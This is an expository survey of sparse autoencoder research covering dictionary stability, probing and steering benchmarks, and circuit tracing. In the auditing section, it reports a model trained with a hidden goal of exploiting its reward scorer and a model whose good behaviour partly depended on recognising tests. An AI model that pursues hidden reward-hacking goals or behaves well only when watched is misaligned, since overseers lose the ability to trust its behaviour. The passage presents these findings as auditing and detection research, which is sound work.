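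"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents can be broken into simpler parts by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

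This shows that many latents contain simpler, recognisable parts. It is weaker evidence that the model has no separate feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the unexplained variance could include a component specific to him. Absorption would also produce this pattern, since an Einstein latent that had absorbed "scientist" and "German" would contain both directions as well as its own.

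### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss so that merging no longer pays. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, but required its first 2,048 latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then its first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss adds up the errors:

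Σₘ ‖h − b − D₁…ₘ z₁…ₘ‖²,

where D₁…ₘ and z₁…ₘ are the first m directions and strengths.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. Without absorption, the smallest dictionary reconstructs the s in s + t and leaves a squared error of 1. With absorption, it reconstructs nothing and leaves an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss, while saving only about 0.12 in L1 penalty on the full code at λ = 0.2. The extra error terms discourage absorption only because the two latents are in different groups, and would not do so if both were among the first 2,048.

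With 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and it usually used one latent for each first letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues also found that larger Matryoshka dictionaries usually did as well as or better than smaller ones, whereas other designs often got worse as they grew. Some of the evidence for this comes from the two tests based on deleting latents, which Chanin's later audit found unreliable.

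Changing the training text can reduce absorption further. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of tokens with "..." while training Matryoshka SAEs, to break up features that usually occur together. With 20 active latents on Gemma-2-2B, absorption fell from about 9% to 5%. With 80 or 160 active latents, absorption was already about 1%, and masking increased it slightly.

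Neither change makes the dictionary unique. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps the early latents general but does not guarantee that another run or another level of sparsity will produce the same latents.

### Changing only the random seed

A simple test of uniqueness is to retrain an SAE from different random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this with the same data in the same order, then paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. For SAEs with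 about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the latents that the runs did not share had good labels, so a single run misses concepts that another would find. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, but larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of features.

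Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent recurs and got a less discouraging result. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This doesn't conflict with the Llama result, because a match required only similar decoder directions, and the model and dictionary were smaller. The table compares several types of SAE on the same layer.

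| Type of SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

The unstable latents mattered less. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, and more of them responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

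Individual unstable latents rarely recurred, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features in a 32-dimensional space, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but those 20 features recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run. Many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, and the random initialization determines which set an SAE learns.

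They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The latents' labels could still score well, as in the earlier experiments on untrained transformers, but few of the latents recurred. Measuring recurrence therefore detects a failure that scoring the labels misses.

Repeatability across runs does not show that a latent is correct. Absorption lowers the loss, so every run may learn the same merged latent. ReLU SAEs were the most repeatable in this comparison and TopK SAEs the least. But the L1 penalty in ReLU SAEs directly rewards merging, and TopK SAEs recovered the most true features in synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

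Researchers can make a more repeatable dictionary by combining runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, kept the ones that recurred most, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

### Circles and other curved features

Some instability may arise because some of the model's own features are not single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to search for features that need several dimensions, and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle suits calendar arithmetic because, if the days are evenly spaced, adding four days means turning by the same angle from any starting day. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models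 use the circles to add days and months. Engels includes this work in a 2025 thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, and says it refutes the hypothesis that every feature is one-dimensional.

It is less clear whether the model uses the whole circle or only seven points on it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Subtracting the average over the seven versions separated the preceding text's effect on all weekdays from its effect on a particular one. Context mainly shifted all seven days together and did not systematically move a day into the gaps between days. This undermines the idea of a continuous ring, but seven points in calendar order can still support arithmetic.

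*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can represent a curved feature, or manifold. A small group of latents can together span the space containing the curve, or separate latents can each cover a piece of it. For the weekday circle, three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every day, but each is active on four or five days, so none has a simple label. Seven latents, one per day, are easy to label, but none represents the order of the days, which the arithmetic depends on.

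In the three-latent version, rotating all the directions by the same angle works just as well. This is why Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla's work. If a concept has several dimensions, we should expect different seeds to produce different descriptions of it.

Subspace SAEs replace single directions with small blocks of directions. The reconstruction becomes

h′ = b + Σ D_g z_g,

where each D_g holds a few directions and only a few blocks are active at once. A block with two directions can represent the weekday plane, and it doesn't matter which axes it uses within that plane. The researcher then interprets the block as a whole, but has to decide how many dimensions a block should have. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a design of this type with ordinary SAEs on the first-letter absorption test and extends the test to families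 of related concepts.

Temporal SAEs use the order of tokens, which ordinary SAEs ignore. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one approach that encourages codes to change smoothly along a text and another that separates what the context makes predictable from what is new. They treat these, like subspaces, as alternative units whose value depends on whether they capture the distinction a researcher cares about.

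### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that the standard approach may work after all if the dictionaries are large enough and enough latents are active. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features, called atoms, from a much larger set. They also assume that the atoms' directions are distinct enough for the activation to determine which atoms are present.

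They prove that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K latents. A dictionary with fewer directions must use at least 2K latents on some activations. This rules out replacing "blue" and "square" with a single "blue square" latent, because the theorem assumes that the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary separately, and a single latent can reproduce only one ratio between them.

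Real dictionaries are smaller than the full set of atoms, so the more useful result is Peng and colleagues' recovery principle. An SAE with m latents and the right sparsity recovers an atom if it is common enough compared with all the atoms outside the m most common, taken together. As m grows, the dictionary should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as i^(−α), with α above 1, the guarantee covers a number of atoms that grows as m^(1−1/α), where m is the number of latents. With α = 1.5 and 131,072 latents, this is about 51, times an unknown constant. If α is below 1 and there are many more atoms than latents, the guarantee may cover none. The latent frequencies that Michaud and colleagues measured in two Gemma SAEs suggest that α may be below 1. In simulations, however, SAEs recovered a much larger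 share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

The theory also predicts that splitting reverses. Suppose a model has atoms for pets, dogs and cats. With room for one latent, an SAE learns a mixture that responds to all pets. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so the general latent disappears. With three, it can learn all the atoms, and the general latent returns. Absorption could still leave the general latent inactive, but Peng and colleagues assume a specific atom can be stronger than the general one. A merged latent would then sometimes add too much of the general direction, and the general latent could not subtract the excess because its strength cannot be negative.

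They tested the predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In one test, they looked for latents that respond to words starting with "a". The table shows the share of words with each beginning that activated the best of these latents.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
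| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent did return, but dictionary size may not be the main reason. The two smaller SAEs used 32 active latents and the largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller ones to 128, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mostly from too strict a limit on active latents. On this view, dictionaries such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet were too sparse, and the related latents that cluster in them, such as those for places in San Francisco, are mixtures that share a common atom.

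About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal components analysis, the overlap between datasets was at most 15% and usually near zero. In reply to the work on manifolds, Peng and colleagues also show that small sets of latents can trace out curves for dates and colours, so a curve may reflect which atoms occur together rather than a separate kind of feature.

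These results fit the seed experiments better than the headline figures suggest. The 70% that persist are about 2,900 directions, or about 2% of the largest dictionary. They tend to be the more common features, and Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that common latents recur more often. Common features may therefore be fairly stable while most of a large dictionary still depends on how it was trained. The rare features that researchers build large dictionaries to find are in the less stable part.

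Embedding models are also an easier setting in one respect, because they turn a whole text into one vector that summarises it for tasks such as search. A residual stream vector belongs to a single token and also carries information that later layers use to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next test of the theory.

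## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods on practical tasks

A sparse autoencoder's latents could still detect harmful requests or steer a model even if they change from one training run to the next. Researchers can measure success at such tasks without knowing the model's true features. A fair test compares the autoencoder with the method someone would otherwise use. That is usually a linear probe for detection, and a prompt, fine-tuning or a direction computed from labelled examples for steering.

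### Sparse probing

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the activation at the last token in layer 20. The baselines, logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, used this activation directly. For the SAE probes, they first encoded the activation with an SAE, then kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those.

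SAE probes had a plausible advantage over ordinary probes, which use thousands of coordinates and can overfit a small training set. If a few latents already represent the concept, a probe restricted to them should need fewer examples and overfit less. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore focused on difficult conditions: as few as two training examples, classes as rare as 5% of the data, up to half the labels flipped at random, and test texts that differed systematically from the training texts.

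With so many datasets and probes, some SAE probes will win by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and compared the resulting test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. In the harder conditions, the practitioner picked SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets, but the average still did not improve. Noisy labels make validation scores unreliable, so for that condition the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

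Logistic regression also performed better when the test texts differed from the training texts. An SAE probe can fail on such texts, as happened with a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The label did not indicate that the latent was specific to English.

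Earlier, in 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology. They took each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread out. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same pooling on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes with pooling beat the baselines on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token.

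But those baselines still used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had also pooled their baseline, by taking the highest value of each raw coordinate, but this works poorly because single coordinates rarely mean much. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent gain from pooling came from a weak baseline.

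Among eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the difference was well within the noise.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to safety work: detecting whether a user intends harm, regardless of whether the model complies. Using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others. Some harmful prompts had additions meant to get past the model's refusals, and some harmless ones contained alarming text. The test prompts drew on different source datasets and used different alterations, so a probe that had learned the quirks of the training prompts would do worse on them.

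Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to generalise better, since a few well-chosen latents should capture the concept and ignore the quirks. They found the opposite:

| Probe | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Prompts from a different distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | AUC 1.0 | AUC 1.0 | AUC 0.999 |
| One latent | Could not fit them | Worse than the linear probe | Worse than the linear probe |
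| About 20 latents | Fitted them | Generalised well | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because they had not been trained on real conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data did no better.

Another experiment suggests that the restriction to 20 latents is not the whole problem, because the SAEs also lose relevant information. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had almost the same AUC as one trained on the original activation, but on the different distribution its AUC was 0.048 lower. Chat fine-tuning reduced this gap only to 0.039.

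The linear probe scored 0.999, which left the SAE probes almost no room to do better, so this test could hardly have produced evidence in favour of SAEs. It also doesn't show why the SAE probes did worse. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts that depends on what the labellers counted as harmful, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to represent it. Alternatively, the dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions. Smith and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, the latents did not supply a concept that a simple linear probe finds easily. This result and similar ones elsewhere led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

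### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering models, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents for those layers, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. Supervised methods learned from 144 example texts per concept, half of which expressed it.

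The simplest of these methods is difference in means. If μ₁ is the average activation on texts with the concept and μ₀ the average on texts without it, the steering direction is μ₁ − μ₀, and steering changes each activation h to

h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)/‖μ₁ − μ₀‖,

where α sets the strength. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, also uses one direction per concept, but trains it both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the example texts. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights.

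For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
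| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Any answer that scores above zero overall scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six of the SAE-steered answers failed completely on at least one of the three counts. ReFT-r1 also used a single direction per concept and did much better, so steering along one direction does not inevitably produce poor scores.

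Methods that detect a concept well do not always steer a model well toward producing it. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE latents. Using the example texts to choose latents made them far better at detection but did not improve their steering. Detection was fairly easy in this benchmark, since a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914. The supervised methods could learn the typical vocabulary of the example texts, which an SAE latent with a fixed label could not do.

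Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels explain part of the SAEs' poor performance. The labels describe the text that activates a latent, often at the level of single tokens, but steering depends on how the latent's direction changes the output.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to label latents better. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, where users tag each post with its topics. They treated each latent as a detector that flags a post if the latent is active on enough of the post's tokens, and matched latents with the tags they predicted best. They then dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

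When Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents, scores at several sites were close to LoRA's 0.6 in AxBench, though still below prompting. Randomly chosen latents with their original labels scored about as badly as before, which suggests that the selection and labelling caused the improvement. Removing the filter for effects on the output lowered the scores only modestly, so latents that detected a tag well usually also made the model write about it.

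However, LoRA's score is not directly comparable with the SAE's, because LoRA was tested on AxBench's concepts and the SAE latents on popular tags such as "baseball". The tags were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts. The method also starts from latents that work and finds names for them, whereas someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that there is no good latent for it.

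### Steering towards a language

Testing whether a method can control the language of a model's answers avoids the labelling problem, because a program can identify the language and texts in each language are easy to collect. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), by Daniil Gurgurov and colleagues, tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of answers in the chosen language with their relevance to the question.

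On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference in means averaged 84.5, setting language-specific neurons averaged 80.1, and asking for the language in the prompt averaged about 67. The SAE version of difference in means, which took the averages over latent codes and decoded the result, averaged 42.3. It scored below ordinary difference in means in all 32 languages, by between 2 points in Tibetan, where neither worked, and 86 in Vietnamese.

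Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this comparison is between two whole procedures and does not isolate the dictionary's effect. SAEs were available for only five of the model's layers, and the reported settings use layer 25 for the SAE and layer 20 for the plain direction. The difference in layer probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the SAE at layer 20 did worse than the one at layer 25. Reconstruction error isn't a simple explanation either, because the researchers added the error back after editing.

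Steering strength is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. CLaS-Bench lists a strength of 5 for both methods in its settings, but its discussion reports that the SAE worked best at 15. Equal strengths also may not change the activation by the same amount, because the SAE version fixes the length of the difference between latent codes, and decoding that difference through overlapping directions can make it longer or shorter. The results are a good reason to use the plain direction to change a model's language, but the 42-point gap does not measure how much worse the dictionary itself is.

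Prompting did better than difference in means in AxBench but worse in CLaS-Bench, so neither is always the stronger baseline. In CLaS-Bench, prompting almost always failed when the target language was English, scoring 7, because the model kept answering in the language of the question. But it did far better than difference in means for Swahili, Georgian and Maltese.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means removing a model's knowledge of one subject while leaving its other abilities intact. In 2024 Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to do this for hazardous biology by fixing the values of related latents as the model ran. To avoid counting lucky guesses as knowledge, they kept only the multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma-2B and 522 for Gemma-2-2B, so the results concern only a selected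 part of the benchmark.

Kantamneni and colleagues cite this work as a negative result, in which the SAE method was less effective than the baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the results across several topics as mixed. One difficulty is that a fixed edit also applies to harmless text that activates the same latents. Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a later method, uses latents to detect whether the input concerns the forbidden subject and edits the activations only if it does. Other methods, such as CRISP, use latents to guide permanent changes to the weights.

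Editing a model at run time leaves the knowledge in its weights, so anyone who can turn the edit off gets the knowledge back. Changing the weights permanently avoids this, but a little retraining may restore the knowledge. The published tests use different questions and different measures of what the model should retain, so they do not establish a ranking of these methods.

In at least one comparison of this general kind, suppressing SAE latents worked better than the baselines, with few labelled examples available. Adam Karvonen and colleagues did this in 2024 to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in its code. Smith and colleagues consider this case somewhat contrived and think an SAE probably captures such a simple concept easily.

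### Finding problems nobody had named

All these tasks start from a concept that someone has already chosen. In a 2025 position paper, Kenny Peng and colleagues proposed using SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. This fits most of the results above. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples of a known concept, but they train an SAE without specifying which concepts matter. When the concept is unknown, they have no labels to train a probe on, while a trained SAE already provides thousands of candidates.

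Smith and colleagues found such a case in their own data when they looked for latents that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best latents responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned punctuation instead of harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe benefited from the cleaning too, so its near-perfect score partly depends on work done with an SAE.

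Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries. The first was in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to detect bad grammar often activated on sentences labeled as grammatical, and many of these labels turned out to be wrong. The researchers then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with about 25% of the original labels. On the sentences where they disagreed, the latent was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels, presumably because the latent had not been trained on the wrong labels.

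The second discovery was in a dataset of human- and AI-written texts. A latent that responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style.

Researchers could have made both discoveries with simple baselines, which weakens the claim that discovery requires an SAE. In CoLA, the logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences. For the second dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

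They don't show that a baseline would have been as good in practice, because the researchers tried it after learning from the latents what to look for. A probe also gives only one direction, which mixes everything that separates the two classes. If harmful and harmless prompts differ in punctuation, length and topic, the texts that activate the probe most strongly may reveal only the largest of these differences, whereas an SAE can provide a separate latent for each. Public websites such as Neuronpedia already hold labels for many latents, which makes the search quick. Smith and colleagues add that the SAE need not belong to the model under study, because the aim is to inspect the data.

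In 2025 Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues applied the same idea to generating hypotheses in social science. They trained SAEs on embeddings of texts such as news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as how many readers clicked, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions serve as hypotheses to test on new data. On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the competing methods. This result is better evidence for the proposal than the debugging examples, because it compares SAEs with other methods at discovery. But the findings are about texts and readers, and do not depend on whether the latents match anything a language model computes.

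### Auditing models

Auditors look for unwanted properties in a model without knowing in advance what they are. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the system that scores models' answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. Three found it, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches through the training data.

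The exercise shows that SAEs can help in a realistic search, but it doesn't show how much they add. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. An outside auditor may well have the weights but not the training data, in which case latents could matter more.

Anthropic also used SAE latents to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. It looked for latents that had become more active during the later stages of training, and found some that respond to fake or suspicious situations. Suppressing representations of this kind made the model misbehave more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising that it was being tested. Once researchers suspect that a model recognises tests, they can write contrasting examples and compute a direction from them without an SAE, so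 the latents are most useful earlier, when researchers don't yet know which examples to write.

Rare concepts and absorption remain problems even for discovery, so an audit that finds nothing in the latents does not show that the model is free of flaws. A better test of the proposal would be to hide several flaws of different sizes in datasets or models and give teams a fixed amount of time to find them. Some teams would have an SAE, and others would have only probes and searches of the data. The Anthropic exercise came close to this design, but the SAE was not the only difference in what the teams could access.

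## Using sparse features to trace a model's computation

An auditor who finds a suspicious latent still has to work out what activated it and what it changed afterwards. SAEs help little with this because each one describes activations at a single point in the model. Suppose a latent for Dallas is active in one SAE, and a latent for Texas is active in another SAE five layers later. The Dallas latent may have activated the Texas latent, or both may depend on something earlier.

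Labels usually describe only what activates a latent, so they are not enough to establish what the latent does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each latent's direction with the model's output weights to see which tokens the latent promotes. Using cutoffs they calibrated by inspection, they found that only about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2's SAEs promoted a coherent group of tokens. Some of the others may act through attention, by changing which tokens a later layer draws information from.

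The MLP layers between two SAEs also make tracing harder, because one latent's influence on later computation can depend on the strength of another, so no single number describes it. For example, if a neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of two latents, raising a from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 when b is 1 but has no effect when b is 0.

### Networks that imitate layers

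A transcoder avoids this problem by taking the place of an MLP layer. It reads the layer's input and is trained to reproduce the layer's output, so the nonlinear step happens inside its latents. The direct connection between latents in two layers is then a fixed number, the dot product of the direction the earlier latent writes and the direction the later one reads. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits this way in 2024, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same design to models that also take images.

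| Network | What it reads | What it must reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP layer | The output of that layer |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers | All of those activations |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer, with each latent reading one layer | The outputs of all the MLP layers, with each latent writing to its own layer and later ones |

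A crosscoder can use one latent for a feature that persists through many layers, but it reproduces what it reads, so it does not show how the model computed the feature. A cross-layer transcoder does aim to imitate the computation. If zₖ is its code at layer k, its reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

y′_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} zₖ,

where the sum runs over all layers k up to ℓ, and D_{k→ℓ} holds the directions that latents at layer k write to layer ℓ.

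Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several layers, make circuits shorter. In many models the residual stream's vectors grow with depth, so information fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced all of these latents with latents in layer 1.

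The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's small commercial model at the time. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and left 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained. They estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

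### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the latents active on one prompt influence each other and the model's output. To build one, researchers first replace all the MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder, creating a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement is too inaccurate to use in place of the original, partly because errors in early layers disturb the later ones.

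The researchers therefore adjust the replacement model to the prompt under study. For each token and layer, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction, as a constant called an error node. They also freeze each attention head's pattern, which is the share of its attention that it gives to each earlier token, and the normalisation, which divides the stream by its size before it enters a layer. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the errors would differ on another.

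With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds. Each edge in the graph is the product

A = a × w,

where a is the source latent's strength and w is the linear weight from source to target. The weight adds up every route between them, both directly through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads.

Suppose a "say Austin" latent, which promotes that word as the next token, has a threshold of 1. A Texas latent with strength 4 writes a direction whose dot product with the direction "say Austin" reads is 0.5, so its edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A "capital" latent with strength 3 is active on an earlier token. One attention head gives that token 40% of its attention and transforms the latent's direction into one whose dot product with the direction "say Austin" reads is also 0.5, so this edge is 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. An error node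 adds 0.3, which brings the total input to 2.9, so "say Austin" is active. Without the Texas latent, the input would be 0.9 and "say Austin" would be inactive.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the inputs to each node to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. They keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, which usually removes 90% of the nodes. They then manually group latents with similar roles. The same steps work with neurons in place of latents, an approach that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defends.

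The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the latents' strengths, insert the resulting MLP outputs into the original model, and check whether the effects match those the graph implies.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

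The graph contains both routes. In one, latents for Dallas feed latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" feed a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-naming groups then both feed latents that promote "Austin". In the other, edges run directly from the Dallas latents to the Austin latents.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left the capital-naming group largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming group made the model give answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas latents with California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

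The swap is good evidence that later parts of the model use a representation of the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce California's capital. It does not show how much the indirect route normally contributes compared with the shortcut. The edits were also large. To suppress a group, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its usual strength, because setting it to zero often changes the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

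The method guarantees some of the agreement between graphs and interventions. Lindsey and colleagues hold the edited MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer and keep the attention patterns frozen. Up to that layer, other latents must respond as the graph implies, because both calculations use the same linear weights. The real test is whether the effects continue through later layers to the output, so the researchers treat changes in the model's answers as their most important evidence.

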